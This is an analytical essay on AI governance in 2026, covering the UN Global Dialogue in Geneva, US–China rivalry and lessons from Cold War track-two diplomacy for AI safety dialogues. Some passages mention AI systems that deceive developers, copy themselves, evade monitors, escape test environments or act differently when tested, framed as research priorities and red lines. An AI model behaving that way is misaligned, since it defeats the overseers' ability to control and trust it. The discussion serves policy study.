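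More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. At least 30 of the 193 nations that Guterres described as stepping through a door together sent no delegation. The United States took part only at working level. Its speaker, a White House adviser, argued that governments should use AI actively and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand the technology better (G20 Interfaith Forum, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*).

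The delegates did not negotiate a declaration. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, told them that the aim was not to eliminate differences but to understand them better. The co-chairs then wrote a summary in their own name. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence":

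1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
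4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Since no government had to approve this list, a delegation that disliked a point could ignore it. The points are also hard to oppose. The first mentions risks without naming any, and the fourth does not specify what the UN should do once it has brought everyone together.

Safety is the most surprising omission. None of the four points mentions frontier AI, testing or loss of control, even though safety was one of the meeting's four themes and Guterres had put it first among his priorities. In the opening session, which the UN transcribed as *Setting the Scene*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The UN Panel had just warned the delegates that safeguards were falling behind.

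Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, complain that the discussions rarely identified the companies and governments responsible for particular harms, and largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. The Dialogue's mandate excluded warfare but not surveillance. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on specific uses, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The coalitions argued that the US-led resolution of 2024 already supported such limits. None of the four points contains a ban, although UNESCO's members had rejected mass surveillance and social scoring five years earlier.

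Child protection is the most concrete subject on which governments seem to be converging. Guterres proposed a pledge for companies to test any system that children can access, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. Three weeks earlier, G7 leaders, including the American president, had called for chatbots suited to a user's age and coordinated action against AI-made abuse images. Kratsios also put protecting children first when he described the national AI law his government wanted. Governments can agree on this without agreeing on how powerful AI will become, and hardly anyone regards the harm as speculative.

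### Why governments put capacity first

Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they were not a poll. Still, the split does not seem to be simply between rich and poor countries. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other group, as Aneja and Gupta point out. Some governments therefore probably ranked the issues differently from organizations in their own countries.

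Developing countries make several arguments for their order, one of which is about dependence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how most countries have to choose between closed American systems and downloadable Chinese ones. A country that can only buy AI has little influence over how it works. Guterres told the delegates that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public spending on AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison.

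Another argument is that countries cannot use AI safely until they have the capacity to oversee it. Suppose an American company offers Malawi's health ministry a chatbot that advises nurses. The company has tested it thoroughly in English, but many patients describe their symptoms in Chichewa. Unless the ministry has people who can test the chatbot in that language and investigate mistakes, it will not know whether the chatbot is safe. eTrade for all reported from Geneva that Urvashi Aneja called this lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. Developing countries need help evaluating AI systems, writing rules for buying them and reporting incidents.

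The argument is convincing for that kind of capacity, but "capacity" also covers data centers and subsidized computing power. A government that receives $10 million for it could spend it all on chips and still be unable to test the chatbot. Aneja and Gupta object more generally that the UN treats access to AI as desirable in itself, which distracts from who profits and whether the technology helps at all. The co-chairs' phrase "capacity, not access alone" addresses part of this objection, though how governments divide the money would address more of it.

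At the February meeting in New York, governments said they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. But each government has a limited budget and few officials who understand AI, so it has to set priorities. These priorities are close enough for governments to accept each other's as legitimate, which is as much agreement as this subject requires. Nothing in the co-chairs' four points suggests that delegates discussed what they would give up.

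### The American objection and the replies

The US government objects to more than the wording of particular texts. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi. He argued that AI policy must be local because it has to suit particular people, and that international efforts were either "purely symbolic" or deprived countries of self-determination. He said rules written for "speculative risks" would protect dominant companies and keep poorer countries out of the market, and that central control in the name of safety would make tyranny more likely. He criticized the Global Dialogue by name for "a general atmosphere of fear".

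The administration also distrusts China's influence. Its 2025 AI Action Plan criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

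This is a sharp change from March 2024, when Vice President Harris welcomed the American resolution and said that "all nations must be guided by a common set of understandings" (Harris, 2024, *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*). It is also a change from 2019, when the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

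UN officials reply that the Global Dialogue complements existing efforts and does not centralize anything, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports. That is true of the meeting, which can't issue rules. But Guterres said in Geneva that systems with global reach "must meet standards worthy of global trust", and someone would have to set those standards. So the American government is wrong about what the Global Dialogue can do now, but not about what some of its supporters hope it will lead to.

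Guterres also disputed the idea that governance hinders innovation. He argued that people trust aircraft, medicines and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Kratsios had used nuclear power to make the opposite point, describing it as a source of abundance that fearful governments abandoned for decades. The history of nuclear power partly supports both arguments. Expensive safety requirements slowed construction in the United States, but so did the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which destroyed much of the public's trust.

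China argues that every country should have a say in AI governance. At the Security Council in September 2025, it warned that this governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. This position serves China's interests, since decisions by consensus at the UN would dilute American influence. China also accepts the idea of international oversight within the UN, while the United States opposes it, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The EU put more weight on evidence. In its Geneva statement, the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it said that a credible scientific baseline could help prevent "a race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost.

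This disagreement is partly about what to expect from AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that worrying about existential risk was an "ideological fixation". Someone who believes that will see little benefit in a global safety standard and notice mainly its drawbacks. Removing every hint of central control from the UN's plans would not change that belief.

American officials are more flexible about dangers they consider real. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he added that it was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

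### Rival clubs

The United States and China have each formed a group outside the UN. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap".

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, mainly aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Ten new partners joined at its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg told the summit governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction.

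Neither the Chinese organization nor Pax Silica has much to show so far. At a discussion that Brookings helped to organize in July, participants called the Chinese organization "more of an optics exercise" and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Several also asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. The State Department had just invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system to speed shipments through Panama's ports. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarize the discussion in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* without naming the speakers. The remarks are opinions rather than findings.

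Countries can join these clubs and still work at the UN. El Salvador and Costa Rica both joined Pax Silica in June. Ten days later El Salvador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue, which Costa Rica and Spain had helped to create by leading the negotiations. The EU and Germany joined Pax Silica too, and the EU still has its AI Act, the kind of law American officials complain about.

The two groupings do not seem to disagree about the facts of AI either. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought views of the risks were converging across international meetings, partly because of the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. They also noted that Chinese AI law uses the AI Safety Report's main risk categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

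The groupings do divide one word. American and Chinese officials both promise countries "sovereignty" in AI, but they mean different things by it:

- China's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026).
- Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people.
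- Helberg rejected the idea that a country should control every part of its supply chain, and offered "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

Each definition allows a country to remain sovereign while buying AI from the government that proposed it.

For now, the clubs differ more in who belongs and who claims to lead than in how they understand AI. That could change if they adopt separate technical standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A regulator in Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica, might then disagree with one in a country that uses Chinese tests about whether the same agent is safe.

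### What New York can decide

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, led by the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis. Like the first, it has no power to make law, so it cannot impose limits on the United States or China or order a company to test a model.

It could still make progress on shared terms and ways of comparing facts. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries achieve a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House interprets this as shared terminology, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests that work in many languages. Countries would keep their own laws but could translate between them. Specialists need months to draft a list of shared terms and categories, so delegates could endorse one in two days in May but not write it. The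 Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended using the time between the two sessions to prepare more structured proposals.

The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* web page describes the meeting as a yearly event, but the General Assembly has scheduled only the 2026 and 2027 sessions, in a paragraph that the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reproduces. The UN Panel has a three-year mandate. More than 500 of the submissions made before the Geneva meeting included a request to continue the process. The Assembly could arrange this when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, but by then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, who may care less about AI than Guterres did.

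The Assembly may also find it harder to agree than it did in 2024. On November 25, 2026, one of its committees voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU both objected, but the EU had praised the Global Dialogue in July, so countries that voted against the draft did not necessarily oppose the New York meeting.

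## Do unofficial dialogues change what governments believe?

Unofficial dialogues can change what a government believes, but in the clearest case this took years, and political leaders had other reasons to listen. During the Cold War, American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues that defenses against nuclear missiles could make war more likely, and the two governments later agreed to limit those defenses. Unofficial talks on AI have produced many joint statements, but there is little evidence that they have changed what any government believes.

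In theory, such "track two" talks work in four steps:

1. Experts from rival countries meet in private, often in a third country, and speak for themselves.
2. They develop shared concepts, such as a common account of how an accident could start a war.
3. They report what they have learned to officials at home.
4. The officials change their government's position.

Participants can usually confirm everything about a dialogue except whether it changed a government's position. A government that adopts an idea after a dialogue may have got it from somewhere else, or may have wanted the policy anyway.

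### From Pugwash to arms control

During the Second World War, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to let scientists talk across the coming divide with the Soviet Union. Churchill thought Bohr should be locked up, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 1996). Such talks became possible only after Stalin's death in 1953. Two years later, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein publicly appealed to scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. In 1957, 22 people met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed.

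Other channels developed alongside them, including a smaller US–Soviet study group on disarmament and the Dartmouth Conferences, which *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) includes among the main unofficial networks of the period.

The Americans brought to these meetings a new theory that enemies could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons, even if they kept the rest. A seminar run by Harvard and MIT had worked out the idea around 1960. Its participants included the economist Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, and several people who soon joined the Kennedy administration, such as Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. In Washington, the experts therefore did not have to persuade the government from outside.

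Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that these Americans formed an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of experts with shared beliefs and goals, and that they played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control. Because nuclear-armed countries had never fought a war against each other, leaders could not learn from experience what such a war would be like or how to prevent it, so they relied unusually heavily on experts' models.

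### Why a defense can be dangerous

In March 1961 the Soviet Union became the first country to shoot down a ballistic missile in a test, and its leaders expanded the program. They had good reason to want a defense, since the last invasion had killed more than 20 million of their people.

American scientists thought that a missile defense would not work and would be dangerous if either side believed it did. An attacker could overwhelm it with decoys or extra warheads, so building one would mainly encourage the other side to build more missiles.

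Missile defenses could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and a defense that can stop 100. If Country A fires first and destroys 900 of Country B's missiles, B has only 100 left to fire back, and A's defense can stop them all. But if B fires all its missiles first, 900 get through. The defense does little against a surprise attack, but it could save the attacker from retaliation. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to fire first and would know that the other side did too.

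The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defenses at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. In talks that year, Americans also proposed a treaty to limit such defenses. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), two senior Soviet scientists later helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

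Their government was slow to accept this argument. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin was indignant that anyone could object to a weapon that only defended people. But a year later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. In May 1969 a Soviet military journal published the argument that defenses could make a crisis less stable (Kaufman, 1994, *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*). Formal talks began that November. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country to defend only two areas, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

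### Persuasion or self-interest?

Soviet scientists gave unofficial talks much of the credit for international agreements. In September 1972 the Soviet Academy of Sciences drafted a report, which Evangelista later found in its archive, on fifteen years of the Pugwash conferences. It said that people who knew the problems well could meet at the conferences and then "unofficially inform" the responsible government bodies. Millionshchikov listed six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals.

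Millionshchikov had taken part in the talks, so he had an interest in their success. His list also includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union later violated with a huge secret program. A government can evidently sign a treaty that scientists proposed without accepting the beliefs behind it.

A later letter supports the same conclusion as the report but has a similar weakness. After President Reagan proposed a new missile defense in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, they credited American physicists with persuading leading Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that such defenses would not work and would speed up the arms race. But the committee was also looking for American allies against Reagan's plan, which gave it a reason to give the Americans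 generous credit.

The fullest case for the scientists' influence is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews. It concludes that unofficial networks at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) found the argument powerful. However, Evangelista told an interviewer in 1994, while he was writing the book, that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

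Other scholars explain the treaty by what each government stood to gain. *Pravda told the truth* (Tigay, 2012) surveys historians who see Soviet foreign policy as the pursuit of national interest. One of them, Nicolai Petro, argued that Moscow wanted arms talks to cancel out American superiority and avoid a new race in missile defenses. These defenses were also extremely expensive, and new missiles carrying several warheads could overwhelm them. Evangelista accepts that such factors mattered, and adds that the two countries had by then reached rough nuclear parity.

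In Kaufman's account of the struggle inside the Soviet government, civilian leaders could overrule the military only when they had a "policy handle", a way to redefine a question so that the generals no longer had sole authority over it. They had one for missile defense but not for Soviet plans for fighting a war in Europe. Those plans stayed the same even though they contradicted the leadership's aim of keeping any war from becoming nuclear.

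The American government had strategic reasons too. In June 1972 Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. But American scientists had made almost the same argument to Soviet scientists in 1964, and Kissinger had attended the seminar where such ideas took shape. As with ozone, experts had helped a government work out its interests.

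Cost and parity explain why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement in the late 1960s, but not why they came to believe that limiting defenses would make them safer. Kosygin had rejected that idea in 1967. His government could have learned it from McNamara, who argued for it directly and in public, as well as from the scientists. But the scientists had started three years earlier, and they left Soviet leaders with respected experts of their own who understood the argument. Such experts would have been useful to a premier who wanted to overrule his marshals. Most likely, the idea came from the talks, while money and strategy determined when the government adopted it.

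The agreement did not last forever. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defenses against smaller nuclear powers.

### Scientists who fear the same thing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) deliberately follow the Cold War example. Four computer scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement:

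| Meeting | Main assertion | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety is critical | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI could threaten human existence "within our lifetimes", so developers need red lines | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good" | Bengio, Yao, Hinton |
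| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries must cooperate against the risk of AI pursuing goals that people did not intend | Yao, Hinton |
| London, 2026 | States face a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang |

The Ditchley statement was general, judging by *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by CHAI, Russell's research center. In Beijing the signatories became more specific. Their red lines included AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and AI that deceives its developers. They also recalled that scientific coordination had helped avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War, as Silicon UK reported.

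The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, addressed how those lines could be enforced. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross them. An international body might later check how countries applied the rules, and countries that complied could get better access to markets. In Shanghai the scientists turned to misaligned AI, meaning systems with unintended goals, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

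The London signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill who weren't acting for a government would gain some cyberattack capabilities that previously only states had. They added that biological misuse was "not far behind", according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The cyberattack prediction is more useful to a government than another warning about humanity's future, because by mid-2027 anyone can check whether it was right.

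In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' results as a reference in forming policies and regulations. He did not name a regulation, and there is little independent evidence for his claim. The ITU, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its 2025 report on AI governance, which shows that people at the UN read them but not that any government acted on them.

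The Beijing meeting may have influenced the Seoul summit two months later, where ministers recognized the danger of AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The scientists in Beijing had just made both of these red lines. But AI companies had already begun testing for such abilities in 2023, so the ministers could have got the idea from them. China, the country the dialogue was most meant to bring in, did not sign the Seoul text.

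### Agreement on questions

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research began with a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which brought together researchers from American AI companies, Chinese universities and many other institutions. Because the Singaporean government helped organize the conference, the process is closer to track 1.5 than track two.

The participants agreed on what scientists should study, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, includes secure testing facilities and the assessment of loss-of-control risk. It also groups the priorities by policy area, presumably so officials can find the parts that concern them.

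A researcher who thinks loss of control very unlikely can still support studying how likely it is. The Consensus therefore doesn't bring expectations closer together by itself, but it may lead to evidence that does. A fair measure of its influence is whether governments and companies now fund research they would otherwise have neglected. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the AI companies and institutes involved were already working on many of the same problems.

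### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

The talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have a narrower subject, AI in national security, and closer links to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started them in 2019. By January 2025 the two teams had held 11 rounds, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American side.

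Participants described their methods at an event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, so nobody had to perform for an audience. They met in third countries and left time for dinners and private conversations. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail.

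If American generals believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable military AI is, they may expect China to deploy it recklessly, and feel pressure to cut corners to keep up. Chinese generals may reason the same way about the Americans. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos had weakened this argument for cutting corners by showing that experts on both sides knew the dangers. The memos turned what both teams knew into common knowledge, at least among the participants.

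The teams also played out crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system made a mistake during a conventional conflict, and made sure nobody could tell which country the system belonged to. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, which showed what each considered most dangerous.

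The dialogue also exposed differences it could not resolve. Xiao and Zhu (2024) report in *Opportunities in dialogues regarding AI* that the teams agreed on 25 terms for their glossary but still disagreed about how to distinguish a weapon's autonomy from its intelligence.

They also had different expectations of AGI. Ryan Hass, who moderated the Brookings event, had found the Chinese participants more skeptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, attributed this partly to a Chinese tradition that sees intelligence as endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical applications. The second explanation seems more convincing, though neither fits DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company whose founder has made AGI its goal.

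### Who persuaded Xi Jinping?

On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had said so. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had already agreed on this principle, so the Lima agreement is the best test of whether a track-two dialogue on AI has influenced governments.

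Kahl said only that the dialogue had identified this area of agreement and that its members were proud to see the two presidents endorse it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, went much further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

The timing supports the weaker claim. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the two governments' official talks on AI in spring 2024, states that the unofficial teams had built a common understanding on human control of nuclear decisions. Their agreement therefore came before the presidents met. Xiao and Zhu also report that the teams invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments, so the idea very probably reached officials in Beijing.

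Several other facts make it hard to credit the dialogue with changing policy:

- The American government did not need persuading. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022.
- In November 2023, a year before Lima, an outside expert on China said that the White House wanted to discuss the subject with Beijing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).
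- In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China to make the same commitment, as Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported. The glossary did not appear until August, so it can't have given the Americans the idea.
- Another unofficial US–China group, which met in Thailand that spring, also discussed AI in nuclear command, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

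It is unclear why China agreed in November after declining earlier. Official pressure, a wish to end the Biden years on good terms and advice from Chinese participants are all possible reasons. No Chinese official has publicly said which mattered, and no internal document comparable to the 1972 Soviet report has come to light. The dialogue probably made the request easier to accept by showing officials that Chinese experts saw no trap in it, but this is a guess.

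China also gave up little. As one expert told Breaking Defense, "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The mutual declaration was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out, and it left open how much AI may influence the information a president uses to decide. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had to reverse a firm belief and give up most of a weapons program. Even if the Brookings–Tsinghua talks deserve all the credit for the Lima declaration, they have not yet produced a change as difficult as that one.

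### Who gets a seat?

People who join a dialogue on AI safety usually worry about AI already. All four founders of IDAIS had concluded that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and three years later all four signed the London declaration. Their agreement shows that leading scientists in China and the United States share this fear. That is useful to know in Washington and Beijing, where some people assume that the other side cares only about winning. But it is not evidence that Chinese and American experts in general agree. The dialogues are also not independent of the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel, because Bengio helps to lead all three.

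Inviting determined skeptics would make any agreement more impressive but less likely, since the forecasters who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 barely changed their views. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found a reasonable compromise by choosing people for their knowledge of defense and diplomacy rather than for a shared view of AI. But the American members' access to government depends on who is in power, and an administration that rejects "speculative risks" has little reason to listen to its predecessor's officials.

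### Can Chinese delegates speak freely?

Chinese experts who contradict their government in front of foreigners may risk their careers, so Americans can't be sure whether they are hearing a personal opinion or an official message. The problem arose in March 2024, when unofficial talks on nuclear weapons resumed after five years. Chinese delegates said China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because they were "absolutely convinced" it could win a conventional war there, according to Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024). The delegates may have believed this, or Beijing may have wanted the Americans to hear it. The State Department held that such meetings could not replace official talks.

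But a delegate with no ties to the government would have little ability to pass arguments on to it. Soviet participants in Pugwash also needed official permission to travel, and Millionshchikov mattered because he could take an argument home to powerful people. Delegates who speak guardedly can therefore still be useful, because they can report what they hear.

In a centralized state few people have access to the leader, but once the leader is convinced, policy can change quickly. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found support for this in the experience of Soviet arms control experts. As their country opened up after 1989, they could promote their ideas more freely but were less effective in getting the government to carry them out.

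It is unclear whether the same holds for China. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had, and whether China's leaders could act on their advice against the security establishment's wishes. Yao is a promising case because Xi sent him a letter of praise in June 2024, but the letter praised his career and does not show that Xi takes his advice on AI. Evangelista also notes that US–Chinese contacts are much more common than US–Soviet contacts were, so a meeting of scientists is less special.

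For these reasons, some experts would prefer that officials take part. In October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Official approval makes Chinese experts safer to talk to and more likely to talk, though perhaps not more candid.

### What a rival might learn

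Talks about safety can also help a competitor. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably is good for safety, but it also makes them better products and weapons. Training with human feedback, which companies use for chatbots, is a well-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into a huge industry.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, suggests choosing subjects that reveal little about how to build more powerful systems. Its *Topics for Track IIs* recommends methods for detecting abnormal behavior, stopping AI from seeking excessive influence, and testing whether a model could evade oversight. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed exchanges on building test environments that a model cannot escape and on testing models that behave differently when they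 recognize a test. An American company would lose little if a Chinese rival learned to contain its own models better, and might gain a good deal, since an escaped Chinese agent could attack American networks.

The division is not always clear. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might reveal which steps are hardest, and a description of how a model evaded its monitors might help someone train another to do the same. Participants can discuss the design of such tests without exchanging the questions or results. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams avoided much of this problem by working on invented crises and on definitions their governments had already published, which gave neither side any code.

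## Can the United States and China share an understanding while competing?

The American and Chinese governments both warn that AI makes cyberattacks easier and could help someone build a biological weapon. They have held official talks about AI's dangers since 2024, but have agreed on very little in writing. After most of their meetings, each government has given a slightly different account of what they discussed.

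### The same meetings in two accounts

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI on May 14, 2024, in Geneva. They covered AI's risks, global governance and other shared concerns, according to Sun Chenghao's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). Afterwards the White House said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Brookings called the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans probably had nobody to ask about how Chinese companies test their models. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

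The United States and China came closer to a shared understanding in Lima in November 2024. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words.

Neither government mentioned AI in its main account of Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, although the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers Taiwan, trade and Ukraine, while the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to announce the dialogue, and a Chinese spokesperson confirmed it on May 19, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

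Both governments said in May that they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that they meant different things by it. The White House tied it to fairness, reciprocity and a list of deals, while Xi described a relationship in which cooperation comes first and competition stays within limits. Liu called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity would be much less useful in a warning about a runaway AI system, because the engineers who receive the warning need to know exactly what it means.

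On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China Daily's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

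Four days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Within hours, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position did not match what his treasury secretary was proposing in private. By the end of the week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Their texts differed mainly over Trump's term "super intelligence".

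### What happened in November?

Both September texts promised another exchange in November. At a dinner on November 10, Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. 凤凰网's summary, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), says that Xie talked about cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and describes shared testing as something the Americans hoped for.

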